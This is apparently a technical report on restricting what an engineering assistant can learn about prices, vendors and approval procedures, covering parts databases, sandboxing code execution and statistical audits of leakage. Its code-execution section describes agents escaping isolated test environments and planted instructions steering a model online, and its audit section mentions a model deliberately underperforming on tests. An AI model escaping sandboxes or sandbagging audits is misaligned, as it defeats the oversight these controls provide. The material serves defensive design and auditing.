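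The most closed kind of parts database is a small library prepared in advance. In *PCBSchemaGen*, Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) built one with 47 entries, using a language model to extract them from manufacturers' datasheets. Each entry gives the role of every pin, the rules for connecting it and any standard circuits the part fits. It has no field for price, stock or seller. At about 300 tokens an entry, the library is roughly 14,000 tokens long, which one person could read in an afternoon. A typical task uses two to six entries. The system also gives the model text from the datasheet's application section, so someone would have to read that too.

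From this library, the firm's assistant would learn that 47 parts exist and, through the part numbers, who makes many of them, but almost nothing else about the market. The firm would get a schematic with the right pins connected if the library includes a suitable controller. With an open-weight model of 31 billion parameters, the system passed 81.3% of the tasks in one of its benchmarks. The automatic checker examines connections but does not simulate the circuit, so the firm would still need a simulator to find out whether the output is 12 V.

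*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the parts libraries of KiCad, a free program for drawing circuits, installed on the user's computer. A search returns the library name, symbol name, pins and possible footprints (the patterns of copper pads that a part needs). Judged on those fields alone, the tool would pass. Some KiCad libraries are named after manufacturers, which the firm tolerates.

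A second tool in pcbGPT summarises datasheets, and it is much less closed. It follows the link stored with the part, and if the link fails, it searches the web for a PDF. The summary covers pins, supporting components, typical circuits and operating limits, so the model that designs the circuit receives little commercial text. But another model must first process the whole datasheet, from whatever site supplied it. The firm could download the datasheets in advance, screen them and switch off the web search. The tool already reports a part as unavailable if it can't extract the datasheet's contents, and it could do the same if the file is missing.

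On 20 design tasks, the best model was right on the first attempt 90% of the time, but only 72% of the time on the hard ones. For the buck converter, pcbGPT would probably produce a good first draft with some generic parts, since its instructions tell the model to search for "Resistor" rather than a particular value. An engineer would then choose the exact inductor.

*DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews finished schematics. The system finds a datasheet through a service of the distributor DigiKey, the customer's own library or an uploaded file. An automated browser then visits distributors' pages to fetch the document. One model selects the useful pages, and another condenses them into an extract with pin functions, ratings and typical circuits. If the extract scores badly, the system tries another source, making up to five attempts in total.

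The reviewing models receive the schematic, the extracts and a checklist. They could find, for example, that the resistors setting the converter's output would give 10 V instead of 12 V. Their input wouldn't normally include prices. The models that process the datasheets are more likely to receive prices, and the review comments link to the datasheet, so the firm would have to keep those comments out of later prompts. Dumont and colleagues give no figures for how many errors DRCY catches. Customers can run DRCY on their own servers, but the browser could still visit distributors unless the firm removed it and relied on its own library.

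Su and colleagues' system has the broadest access and delivers the most. It searches curated catalogues, the distributor Mouser's live service and manufacturers' datasheets, then simulates the circuit and revises it. For the buck converter, it produced a complete parts list with 29 positions and 22 different part numbers. In simulation, the output was 11.86 V from a 24 V input, and the ripple was 0.07 V against a limit of 0.6 V.

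The parts list shows manufacturers, exact part numbers and, if the system selects only parts in stock, availability on that day. Part numbers can also include purchasing details, such as the final R in the controller's number, UCC28C53DR, which means that the part comes on a large reel. The model receives prices only if the software passes on those fields from Mouser's response, so the firm would have to apply its field list at that step.

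The good results probably don't depend on live access. Over two design tasks, Su and colleagues could verify 70 of 71 part positions in their system's designs, against 4 of 18 for a language model without tools, which put a capacitor rated at 10 V on the 36 V input. That model had no catalogue at all, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of Mouser from that of a stored catalogue. Su and colleagues also describe the test as a "warm-library" evaluation, which suggests the system already had the parts data locally. A firm could probably get most of the benefit from a frozen catalogue, the same selection rules and the simulator.

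The system doesn't optimise cost. The rules require a transistor rated for at least 1.2 times the peak voltage, or about 43 V here, but the system chose one rated at 600 V. Su and colleagues plan to add real-time prices and rank parts by cost, size and losses. The firm could do some of this without prices. A rule favouring ratings below, say, three times the requirement would have excluded the 600 V transistor, and a rough cost band would help with the rest.

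### Substitutes for prices and stock

**Cost bands** work well for comparing two inductors but poorly for comparing whole designs, because they can't be added up. If low means under $0.50, medium means $0.50 to $5, and high means over $5, then a design with one high part and ten low ones costs more than $5. A design with four medium parts costs between $2 and $20, so the bands don't show which design is cheaper. They still reveal the rough order of prices. If the firm recalculates the bands every day, a part's move from medium to high also reveals a price rise, so a yearly update is safer.

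**Relative cost indices** solve the addition problem. If the firm divides every price by the same secret number, the assistant can add the results and compare designs exactly. But as with relative statements in a document, all the other prices can be calculated from one known price. Suppose a common microcontroller has an index of 40 and an inductor has an index of 25. If the model learned in training that the microcontroller costs about $3, it can calculate that the inductor costs about $1.90.

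Rounding reduces the problem. If the firm rounds each index to the nearest power of two on a logarithmic scale, both parts become 32, and the model would estimate $3 for the inductor. The ratio of two rounded indices can be wrong by up to a factor of two, but it is still a usable guide to large differences. Adding random noise to each answer works less well because the assistant can ask repeatedly and take the average, so the noise would have to be fixed once for each part.

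**Availability flags** give one yes-or-no fact per part, but an assistant that checks them every day can see when a shortage begins and ends. If the tool accepts a quantity, the assistant can find the stock level by repeatedly halving the range, as with the price ceiling. The firm can instead base the flag on facts that change more slowly, such as whether the part is still in production and whether a second company makes an equivalent. Designers arguably need those facts more than today's stock level.

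**Frozen catalogues** have the advantages of any snapshot, but they still reveal which parts existed on the date of the copy, and any prices left in them are often close to current ones. Comparing two successive copies shows which parts manufacturers have withdrawn, so the firm should delete the old copy from anywhere the assistant can search. The practical drawback is that the assistant may choose a part that went out of production last month.

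After the assistant has finished, the firm can use ordinary software to look up current prices and stock for the parts list and show them to the engineer without returning them to the model. This keeps the exact figures available for purchasing. However, the engineer's reply can still give the model information about prices. Typing "over budget by $1.20, try again" reveals much more than pressing a button marked "find a cheaper option". The firm can encourage engineers to use the button but can't rely on it, because users are allowed to type what they like.

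### Code execution and the network

A tool that runs any program the model writes can do the work of many tools that aren't on the list, so approving one amounts to approving everything the machine can reach. Python, for example, can open a web page, read the unfiltered catalogue from disk, or call a simulator directly, without the software that removes its output fields. It may also be able to use other services if their access keys are on the same machine.

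Many design tasks don't need it, because the builder can offer narrower tools that fit a curve, solve a set of equations or vary one input of a simulation. In an intermediate approach from Xia and colleagues, the model writes a short piece of Python with the inputs filled in, and a separate rule-based program runs it in a controlled interpreter. For a restricted assistant, that program should work much like an ordinary allowlist, accepting only calls to listed functions with plain numbers or names as inputs and refusing everything else, including loops and imports.

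When engineers need the assistant to run general code, the computer has to enforce the restrictions, not the model. An instruction such as "do not use the internet" works only if the model follows it, and the safety argument is about models that might not. Even a model that tries to comply could break the rule by accident, because some software packages download data the first time they run. An instruction planted in a document could also lead the model to try to go online.

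Du and colleagues run such code in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, and note that containers can also limit network access. By default, they also require a person to approve Python and shell commands. Approval helps, but it is a weak defence on its own because someone who has approved 40 harmless scripts may not read the next one carefully. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from test environments that were meant to be isolated.

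The container should start with no network connection and access only to the files the task needs. The firm should install software packages beforehand, because downloading them from a public package site would require an internet connection. It should also block name lookups, since a program can hide data in them. If the firm keeps a live service, such as a distributor's catalogue, the container can connect to it only through a single gateway that applies the field list. The gateway should also limit the number of calls, because a script can run all ten steps of the price-ceiling search in a second or two.

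## Testing whether restricted facts still get through

After screening the corpus and limiting the tools, a builder still doesn't know what the assistant can find out. An auditor who didn't build it can check by reading a sample of the corpus, questioning the assistant, and seeing whether it can piece together something forbidden from harmless passages. The auditor needs the written specification, a frozen copy of the corpus, the tool allowlist, the screening log, and a copy of the assistant whose search and tools can be switched off separately.

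### Reading a sample of the corpus

If the auditor reads 300 passages drawn at random from the finished corpus and finds no restricted facts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the corpus's passages contain them, as with the firm's 300 test questions. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ clean draws.

A clean sample of 300 is weak evidence, because a 1% bound still allows 10,000 restricted passages in a million. In the earlier filtering example, where 4,000 restricted passages survived in a corpus of about 900,000, a sample of 300 would come back clean about a quarter of the time. To get the bound below 0.1%, the auditor needs a clean sample of 2,995 passages, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), and even that allows nearly 1,000 restricted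 passages in a million. The auditor must also fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good enough invalidates the simple formula.

An auditor who wants a separate bound for each class of restricted fact needs a larger sample, because each extra bound is another chance to be wrong. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) handles a similar problem by dividing the permitted error among the bounds. For six classes, each bounded at 1%, the auditor needs 477 clean passages instead of 299.

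The passages should come from as many documents as possible, since passages from one document tend to resemble each other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the usual correction, which divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ their correlation. If the auditor takes ten passages from each of 30 documents and the correlation is 0.1, the 300 passages are worth about 158, and the bound rises to nearly 2%. (Kaur warns that this is an approximation.)

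Readers also miss restricted facts, especially when almost everything they read is harmless. The auditor can measure how often this happens by mixing in some passages that the filter correctly removed. If the readers catch 90% of those, the bound from 300 clean passages rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

Requiring a completely clean sample can be too strict. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, studied the same rule in lawsuits, where one side must hand over relevant documents and the other wants proof that few are missing. When the required recall was 70%, the rule was more likely than not to reject a collection unless its actual recall was above 94%. A reviewer could also reverse the result by changing one borderline judgement.

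Dimm's alternative tests a filter in stages. If the filter should catch 90% of restricted passages, the first stage uses 25 restricted passages found by reading the unscreened collection at random. The filter passes if it caught all 25 and fails if it caught 20 or fewer. If it caught 21 to 24, the sample grows to 50, then 100, 200 and at most 400 as needed, with narrower limits each time. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2.5% if the filter actually catches less than 85% or more than 95% of restricted passages. This test suits prices, where a few missed passages do little harm. The stricter rule makes sense for approval procedures, where one confirmed miss is reason enough to act.

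### Adding suspect document types

Readers checking a random sample spend most of their time on textbooks and research papers that were probably clean. Suppose half of the 4,000 surviving restricted passages are among 20,000 passages from application notes and scanned reports. One in ten of those 20,000 passages is then restricted, and 50 random draws from them will include at least one restricted passage 99.5% of the time.

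Vets have worked out how to combine the two kinds of sample. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey designed to show that Swiss cattle were free of a viral disease. The survey needed a 99% chance of detecting the disease if 0.2% of herds had it. A stratified random sample would have required 2,259 farms, but 1,241 could give the same assurance if 1,158 were sampled at random and 83 were chosen for having several risk factors, such as imported animals or a location near the border. Each part had a 90% chance of finding the disease, so the chance that both would miss it was 10% of 10%, or 1%.

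The saving depended on how much riskier those 83 farms were, which the researchers estimated from a questionnaire to experts. An auditor's guesses about document types would be at least as uncertain. If the guesses are wrong, the targeted sample loses much of its value, but the random sample still provides its own bound. The auditor should therefore keep the random sample, even if it seems obvious which document types to target.

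For a frozen parts database, the auditor can also send 300 random lookups through the allowlisted call and read exactly what the model receives, including error messages. For a deployment with real users, the auditor can take 300 logged questions and read every passage the search returned for them. If none of those passages contains a restricted fact, fewer than about 1% of such questions expose the model to one. This figure is often more useful than the share of restricted passages in the corpus, because the search returns some passages constantly and others never.

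### Four conditions for the same questions

Reading the corpus shows what is there, but not whether the assistant can find and state it. The auditor therefore writes questions about prices, vendors and regulations and puts them to the same model in four conditions:

- closed-book, with no search or tools;
- with the corpus only;
- with the corpus and the approved tools;
- with the open web, on a separate copy so that nothing it finds can enter the assistant's storage.

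*Leakage* is then the gain over closed-book, $A_c-A_0$, where $A_0$ is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book and $A_c$ is the share in a restricted condition. The auditor uses the open-web score to check the questions. If the model can't answer a question even with the web, its failure with the corpus may only mean that the question is bad. For facts that were never public, such as a firm's sign-off rules, the auditor can give the model the original document instead of web access.

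Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, ran a similar comparison to measure usefulness. They work for Redpine, which sells the literature search they tested, but their procedure is worth copying. The prompt differed between conditions only in its list of tools. When the model had a tool, it had to search first, so it couldn't answer purely from memory. They ran the whole set five times to see how much the scores varied by chance.

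For another set of questions, they wrote answer keys listing two to four facts that a good answer must state, each tied to a quotation from the source. They also flagged questions that a model couldn't answer well even with the source, and questions that it could largely answer without any source. A leakage auditor should group the second kind separately, since these questions show which facts the restriction can't withhold from that model.

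In the closed-book condition, models sometimes decline to give an answer they half know, and *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that ordinary closed-book scores understate a model's knowledge for this reason. If the model declines closed-book but answers when it has documents, the auditor will mistake some of its old knowledge for leakage. Asking for a best guess in every condition mostly fixes this. The closed-book model should also receive only the question, unlike in *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where it also saw a title and abstract. The auditor must decide in advance what counts as correct. For example, a price might count if it is within 20%, and a vendor only if the answer names the right firm.

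### A worked example

These scores are invented. An auditor asks 300 questions, of which the 100 on regulations concern approval steps rather than technical limits.

| Questions | Closed-book | Corpus only | Corpus and tools | Open web | Gain with tools | Gain as a share of questions missed closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on prices | 8 | 11 | 19 | 81 | 11 | 12% |
| 100 on vendors | 34 | 41 | 44 | 90 | 10 | 15% |
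| 100 on regulations | 48 | 57 | 57 | 87 | 9 | 17% |
| All 300 | 90 | 109 | 120 | 258 | 30 | 14% |

The assistant answers 30 more questions with the corpus and tools than closed-book, so leakage is 10 percentage points. Most of the leakage about price comes from the tools, and all of the leakage about approval comes from the corpus.

To calculate a confidence interval, the auditor compares the answers question by question. Say that $b=39$ questions were wrong closed-book and right with tools, and $c=9$ went the other way. With $n=300$ questions, the 95% interval is approximately

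$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which gives 10.0 ± 4.4 points. The real leakage on questions like these is therefore probably between 5.6 and 14.4 points. The formula treats the questions as independent, so five questions about one datasheet shouldn't count as five.

Prices show the largest simple gain, but regulations leak most as a share of the questions the model missed closed-book, at 17% against 12% for prices. The two measures differ because the model already knew 48 of the 100 answers on regulations, so only 52 questions could show any leakage. With 100 questions in each class, the difference between 17% and 12% could easily be chance. If the builder switches to a newer model that answers 80 of the regulations questions closed-book, and the corpus supplies the same 17% of the rest, the simple gain falls from nine points to three or four, even though the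 corpus hasn't changed.

This happens in real tests too. On the public benchmark that Dorm and Vesterbacka used, the model scored 87.6% with no retrieval and 94.4% with Redpine's corpus. Because it started at 87.6%, no corpus could have added more than about 12 points. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the problem by replacing the names in questions and their source passages with new ones that a model was unlikely to know. On QASC, a set of science questions, GPT-5 scored 75% without the passages before the replacement, and the passages added 18 points. After the replacement, it scored 14% without them, and they added 71 points.

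An auditor can do something similar by replacing real vendors and prices with invented ones in a copy of the unscreened documents, then having the builder screen that copy. Any invented fact the assistant states must have come through the screening, apart from an occasional lucky guess. A filter that uses a list of known vendors will miss invented names that it would catch if they were real, so the auditor should add invented names to the list in the same proportion as real ones. If the list covers 90% of the real vendors, it should also include 90% of the invented ones.

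### Combining harmless passages

An assistant could pass both tests and still work out how an approval process runs by combining documents, as in the nuclear files, where no single letter describes the process. To test for this, the auditor lists the separate facts a complete sourcing or approval plan would contain, then asks the assistant for such a plan. The auditor scores only how many of those facts the plan gets right and where they came from.

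The auditor can use the logs to find the passages the assistant read during the attempt, then give them to the model one at a time, and then all together. In another invented example, an approval plan has ten facts. The model gets three of them closed-book and two more when it sees the passages one at a time. If it gets eight when it has all the passages, three facts came from combining them. Screening passage by passage can't catch those three, because no single passage contains them.

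One successful attempt proves that the assistant can let a restricted fact through, but a failed attempt proves very little. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out an audit for AI research agents with the same asymmetry. If the true success rate is 5%, 90 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. If it is 1%, even 96 attempts have only a 62% chance. Attempts are independent only if each starts afresh. Kaur points out that a hundred linked questions from an expert, each based on the last answer, count as one attempt.

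The auditor also needs to know that the test would detect a problem if there were one. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a system known to have the ability in question. Here it could be a copy of the assistant with added passages that together reveal an invented approval process. If the copy assembles that process in nine attempts out of ten, a run of failures on the real corpus is informative. If it never does, those failures could just mean that the model is bad at this kind of task or that the questions were poor. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly could still deceive the auditor, and the safety argument is meant to address that kind of system.

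There is little direct evidence on how well models do this with institutional facts. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from more than one passage. With invented names and exactly the right passages supplied, GPT-5 answered 43% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 73%. Current models are probably better than these, which date from 2025. But combining two supplied passages is much easier than finding a pattern across hundreds of letters, so these scores don't show whether an assistant would discover what satisfies a regulator.

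### Published audits

A search found no published audits of whether a closed corpus leaks prices, vendors or approval procedures, although firms may have run some privately.

Research on leakage from retrieval systems mostly concerns private data. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) review 72 papers on the subject and describe attacks that reconstruct sensitive records from a system's answers or reveal whether its collection contains a particular document. This work makes it plausible that an assistant will repeat restricted facts from its corpus. It doesn't show how often that happens, since the researchers were looking for medical histories or company secrets and often assumed a hostile user. Bodea and colleagues also complain that few of the papers specify what kind of leakage they protect against.

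Other teams use "leakage audit" to mean a check that test answers haven't gotten into the system being tested. *Auditable by Construction* (2026), a study of AI for company finance, removed or falsified the correct answers and source labels in the index and confirmed that the search still chose the same passages. *MIND* (2026), a study of psychiatric consultations, is closer to the corpus sample described here. Its researchers read 100 random entries from their retrieval collection and found no explicit diagnoses. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the entries could still contain one.

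### Who should audit, how often, and when to stop

The power-supply firm's compliance department is a sensible choice to write the test. Its staff know the approval process well enough to ask hard questions about it, and they didn't build the assistant. They must keep their questions and answers out of every system the assistant can search. If the firm wants customers or a regulator to rely on the restriction, it should hire an outside evaluator. Kaur, who works at a company laboratory, argues that better methods can't remove an evaluator's conflict of interest and that independent bodies should hold the test questions.

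A builder can also do the sampling and agree to pass every restricted passage in the sample to the person who approves the deployment. Hunton, a law firm, describes a similar arrangement in a US case. The court approved a random check of the documents that one side's search had treated as irrelevant. Any relevant ones would go to the other side, which could then ask for more. The builder's report should at least give exact counts of failures and trials. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result reported with both numbers.

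The auditor should repeat the questions whenever the builder changes the model, adds a tool or alters what a tool returns. The auditor should also sample the passages added in each corpus update, because earlier checks don't cover them. A yearly audit of everything would catch changes that nobody reported, such as a supplier's service starting to include prices in its descriptions.

Repeat audits need new questions. After a failure, the builder will delete the facts the auditor found, and the assistant will then pass the old questions whether or not the rest of the corpus has improved. Even with new questions, the builder shouldn't be allowed to keep retesting until the assistant passes, because a leaky assistant with a 5% chance of passing each audit by luck has about a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten. Before each retest, the builder should have to explain what was wrong and what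 has changed.

Kaur's rule determines how much evidence to demand by comparing the harm of releasing a bad system with the harm of delaying a good one. Suppose a leakage rate of 1% is unacceptable, 0.5% is acceptable, and the auditor initially considers them equally likely. If a wrong release is twice as harmful as a needless delay, 138 questions with no leaks are enough to justify release. If it is 100 times as harmful, the auditor needs 915. The power-supply firm's 300 questions would justify a release only if the ratio were below about 4.5, which is reasonable for old prices but low for facts about how to get a design approved. However, if the acceptable rate is zero instead of 0.5%, the same 300 questions are enough for a ratio of about 20.

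Some results should stop a deployment whatever the average score. Under the firm's criteria, a single leaked fact about approval, staff or monitoring already does. One successful approval plan in the combination test should also stop it, and the builder should then remove the whole type of document involved. If the assistant fails to find the facts planted in the positive control, the auditor has no result to report, and the deployment should wait until the test works.

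## Usefulness lost in answering questions from the literature

A builder can measure how much usefulness is lost with a closed corpus by giving one model the same technical questions twice, once with web search and once with only the approved literature. The few published comparisons mostly found that curated literature did about as well as the web or better. However, the researchers asked questions whose answers they knew were in the collection. Their results are therefore weak evidence about questions that a closed corpus can't answer, which probably account for most of the loss.

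### Curated literature against web search

LitQA2 is a set of narrow scientific questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports a test of GPT-5.4 on 91 of these questions, without multiple-choice options. The model got 17.6% right closed-book, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with passages from the EMBL service. In the two search conditions, it had to answer from what the search returned or decline.

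The developers treat accuracy as the product of coverage and precision. *Coverage* here is the share of questions the model attempts, not the coverage of the corpus, and *precision* is the share of attempted answers that are right. Accuracy is therefore 0.923 × 0.762, or 70.3%, with web search and 0.956 × 0.826, or about 79%, with the literature service. When run closed-book, the model attempted every question and got 82% of them wrong.

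The split is useful because a wrong answer usually does more harm than a refusal. On four other sets of biology tasks, adding the literature service to GPT-4o left its accuracy at about 35%. But the model attempted 65% of the questions instead of 70%, and its precision rose from 49% to 54%. Users would have received about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 35. (The two runs didn't use exactly the same questions.)

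On LitQA2, the literature service beat web search by about eight questions out of 91, which could be chance. If 13 questions were answered correctly only with the literature service and five only with web search, the interval calculated with the formula from the leakage test would just include zero. The developers were also testing their own service, which uses a live index. OpenAI provided computing credits.

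Dorm and Vesterbacka, who work for Redpine, used the public benchmark SciFact to test whether Claude Sonnet 5 could tell if the published literature supports or refutes each of 208 biomedical claims. The model scored 87.6% closed-book, 93.1% with web search, 94.4% with Redpine's corpus, and 93.9% with the corpus and the web as a fallback. The corpus alone beat web search by under three claims per run, and beat the corpus with web fallback by about one.

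The corpus's small advantage on SciFact might disappear with a better web search service. The comparison used Tavily, which in another test by the same researchers put the right paper in its top ten results for 60.9% of queries. Exa, a competing service, did so for 79.3% of the same queries.

They also wrote 179 clinical questions. A language model drafted each one from a paper in Redpine's corpus, and experts checked it. Claude Opus 5 stated 70.2% of the required facts with web search alone and 80.1% with web search and the corpus. No condition used only the corpus, so the result shows what a licensed collection adds to the web, but not what a user loses when the web is switched off.

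The gain was larger for questions from paywalled papers (14.6 points) than from open-access ones (6.7 points). A firm that pays for journals or standards can give a closed assistant access to text that web search can't reach, and for some questions this may outweigh the loss of web search. The size of the gain is uncertain because a model graded the answers, and the three experts who checked a sample of its grades agreed only moderately with one another.

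In ScholarCatalyst, Kim and colleagues tested a different skill, finding earlier papers whose ideas could help a new project. They asked 184 researchers which papers had helped, or could have helped, their finished projects. They then measured *Recall@20*, the share of those papers that a system puts in its top 20. When Gemini 3.7 Flash searched a corpus of about 191,000 papers, adding web search changed Recall@20 by at most 0.01.

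Web access could hardly have raised that score, because every paper that counted as correct was already in the corpus. An excellent paper available only on the web would have received no credit. The agent could read other web pages, but it could add a web result to its candidate list only if the address contained an arXiv identifier or the title matched a paper in the corpus.

| Test | Source | Closed-book | Web search | Curated literature | Both |
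|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA2, 91 questions, accuracy | *EMBL AI Librarian* | 17.6% | 70.3% | 78.9% | Not tested |
| SciFact, 208 claims, accuracy | Dorm and Vesterbacka | 87.6% | 93.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 179 clinical questions, required facts stated | Dorm and Vesterbacka | Not tested | 70.2% | Not tested | 80.1% |
| 46 questions on a project's main problem, Recall@20 | Kim and colleagues | 31% | Not tested | 39% | 38% |
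| 157 questions on one part of a project, Recall@20 | Kim and colleagues | 24% | Not tested | 47% | 47% |

The closed-book scores in the last two rows are probably too high, because the model also saw the finished paper's title and abstract.

*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for a fixed collection over web search. It tested an open-source research agent, DR Tulu, with web search and then with collections of roughly 40,000 to 50,000 papers. Each question described a paper that the agent had to identify. With keyword search over the collection, the share it identified rose from 36.0% to 63.3% in computer science and from 44.7% to 88.4% in natural science. The target paper was always in the collection, and the agent had far fewer papers to confuse it with than on the web.

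Even so, the corpus helped only when the search method suited the agent. When Hu and colleagues replaced keyword search with an embedding model built for difficult queries, the agent, DR Tulu, identified only 28.0% of the computer science papers, fewer than with the web. They found that DR Tulu writes its queries as strings of keywords, which suit keyword search. A builder who tried only the embedding model might have blamed the closed corpus for the low score.

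*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) reports almost the same average success rates with the live web and with a fixed corpus on 380 tasks that each require a database query and a text search. With one version of the agent software, the model Qwen3.5 solved an average of 32.8% of the tasks per try with the live web and 32.4% with the fixed corpus. With another version, the figures were reversed. The web had a small advantage, of two to three percentage points, in the share of tasks solved at least once in eight tries. The questions came from Wikipedia, other web pages and databases rather than scientific papers, so the result may not carry over to technical literature.

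### Why these questions suit a corpus

To grade an answer, a researcher has to know the right one, and the easiest way to know it is to write the question from a document that contains it. The researcher then has a good reason to drop any question whose document is missing from the collection, because a search system can't find a paper it doesn't have, and its failure wouldn't measure how well it searches.

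*EMBL AI Librarian* reports that the developers kept only the 91 of LitQA2's 199 questions whose source paper they could fetch as full text. For 50 of the other 108, the index listed a full text but the service couldn't retrieve it in the format it needed. Keeping only those 91 is a fair way to compare two search methods, but it removes the questions on which web search would probably have had its biggest advantage.

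A question written from a paper also has a definite, published answer. Engineers often ask questions that no paper addresses, such as why a particular controller chip shuts down in the cold. The answer may be in a manufacturer's correction notice or a forum post, and a corpus of research papers would contain neither. None of these tests measured how often the answer is missing from the corpus for this reason.

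Part of the advantage may still be real. A curated collection has no advertising pages or copied text for the model to sort through. On LitQA2, the model was right more often when it answered from the literature service. But the advantage applies only to questions the model can answer from the collection.

### Accuracy inside and outside the corpus

An assistant's accuracy over all its users' questions depends on how many of those questions the corpus covers. If $C$ is the coverage of the corpus, $A_{in}$ the accuracy on questions whose answer is in the corpus, and $A_{out}$ the accuracy on the rest, then

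$$A = C\,A_{in} + (1-C)\,A_{out}.$$

Published tests of curated literature usually report $A_{in}$. For a closed-corpus assistant, $A_{out}$ is roughly the closed-book score if the model answers from what it learned in training, and zero if it declines to answer.

The LitQA2 figures show how much this matters. The service had the full text for 91 of the 199 questions, so $C$ is about 46%. Suppose the model would score 78.9% on those and 17.6% on the other 108. Its accuracy on all 199 would be

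$$0.457 \times 78.9 + 0.543 \times 17.6 = 45.6\%.$$

Web search scored 70.3% on the 91 questions. It would need to get only about 25% of the other 108 right to match 45.6% overall. It might well do so, although some of those papers are behind paywalls that would block a web search too. The estimate also slightly underestimates the literature service, which could sometimes find the same fact in another paper.

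The formula also gives the coverage at which a closed corpus breaks even. If web search scores 70.3% on every kind of question, then the corpus has to contain the answers to about 86% of users' questions to do as well:

$$C = \frac{70.3-17.6}{78.9-17.6} = 0.86.$$

The figure would differ for another model or subject, but builders can put in scores from their own tests. They should first decide what the assistant does when the corpus has no answer. At 46% coverage, an assistant that answers from its training instead gives about ten extra right answers per hundred questions and about 45 extra wrong ones. For engineering work, it should nearly always decline, or at least mark such answers clearly.

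Coverage matters much less when the model already knows the subject. On SciFact, a model with a corpus covering only 36% of the claims would still score about 90%, because it scores 87.6% on the rest without help. That is about three points below the 93.1% scored with web search. A benchmark of well-known facts can therefore greatly understate how much a narrow corpus hurts users who ask about obscure measurements.

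That 36% comes from another test by Dorm and Vesterbacka, who measured whether a search returns a particular paper. They used Exa's public benchmark of 1,866 queries, and Redpine's corpus had the source paper for 671 of them. After dropping three queries because of technical errors, they found that Redpine's search put the right paper in its top ten for 83.1% of the remaining 668, compared with 79.3% for Exa's own search.

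A search can't return a paper that its collection lacks, so $A_{out}$ is zero here. Over the whole benchmark, Redpine's search would find the right paper for about 30% of queries. Exa, which searches the open web, would match that if it found just over 2% of the papers Redpine lacks. Dorm and Vesterbacka say that they excluded queries for those papers to test retrieval rather than coverage, and that their figures aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

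Redpine's coverage doesn't predict the coverage of other collections. Its corpus has more than 20 million articles but concentrates on biomedicine, and the 668 queries concern only 101 different papers, because the benchmark asks about each paper in several ways. Builders need to measure coverage on their own users' questions. One way is to take 200 logged questions at random and have someone who knows the subject look for each answer in the corpus by hand. If they find answers to 150, coverage is probably between 69% and 81%. If the assistant did the check instead, a failed search would look the same as a missing document.

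Some of the questions that aren't covered will be requests for a forbidden price or the name of a reviewer. The builder should count these separately, because the restriction is supposed to stop the assistant from answering them.

### Narrow subject limits

Coverage is low partly because builders choose documents by subject, while useful ideas often come from a neighbouring field. Kim and colleagues found that 49.5% of the papers their researchers credited came from outside the project's subject area. The projects and nearly all the papers were in computing, so the neighbouring field was often another branch of computing, such as language models for a robotics project.

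Limiting the corpus to each project's own area would have excluded about half of the credited papers. A search that finds 47% of credited papers in the full corpus would then find roughly 24%, assuming the remaining papers were no easier to find. The equivalent share for power-supply design is unknown, but a designer may well need a paper on magnetic materials or heat transfer, and a search for "switching power supply" would miss most of those.

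Choosing documents by their links to known work only partly solves the problem. For questions about one part of a project, the finished paper didn't cite 43.6% of the papers that its author later credited. Topic similarity was no better a guide, since the papers that researchers rejected were at least as close to the question in wording and meaning as those they credited. The real share of overlooked papers may be lower, because researchers made these judgements in hindsight and the benchmark's own software suggested many of the uncited papers.

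A builder can include documents on more subjects without admitting many more of the most sensitive facts. A paper on ferrite materials is no more likely to describe the firm's approval process than a paper on power converters, and excluding documents by type still keeps such facts out. The wider collection will contain some extra supplier names.

### Failed searches in a fixed corpus

The assistant may not find an answer even when it is in the corpus. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 830 hard factual questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. People had checked that the collection contained the evidence for every question.

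GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with keyword search, 35.4% with a good embedding search, and 93.5% when it was given the right documents. The corpus was the same throughout, so nearly all of the difference came from failing to find the evidence. GPT-5, a stronger model, also did better with embeddings, scoring 70.1% compared with 55.9% for keyword search. These models date from 2025, and current ones would score higher.

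A builder whose assistant misses answers should therefore try to improve the search before concluding that users need the web. One simple change is to let the model open whole documents. In the main tests, the model received only about the first 512 tokens of each result. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read further, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Adding documents doesn't reliably help. The researchers enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times its original size (the paper describes it as ten times). With embedding search, the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, presumably because the extra pages crowded out the right ones. With keyword search, its score rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. The original collection already covered every question, so the extra pages could add little except distraction. A real corpus with gaps would gain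 more from new documents.

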